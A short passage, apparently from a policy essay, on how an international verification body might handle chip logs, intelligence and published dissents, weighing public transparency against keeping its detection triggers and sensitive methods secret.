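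The body would also have to publish enough for a sceptical outsider to check whether it had followed its own rules. It could release commercial satellite images, a general account of its methods and the measured error rates of its tests. It should not reveal exactly what triggers an alarm, because violators could then avoid triggering one.

Full chip logs and secret intelligence would have to stay with a smaller group. Daley suggests a panel, either security-cleared or trusted by both sides, that would protect sensitive methods but release its conclusions and how uncertain they are. He would also let the inspected side verify what information the inspectors had collected, kept and disclosed. This check might persuade a government to share more, but it could not control what a rival's intelligence services worked out from other sources.

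Dissents and replies from accused governments are much easier to publish than logs. A published dissent might weaken a finding on release, though probably less than a leaked dissent would, as in the dispute over Douma. Governments without their own intelligence would benefit most from published dissents, because they could see which parts of a finding the experts considered weak.
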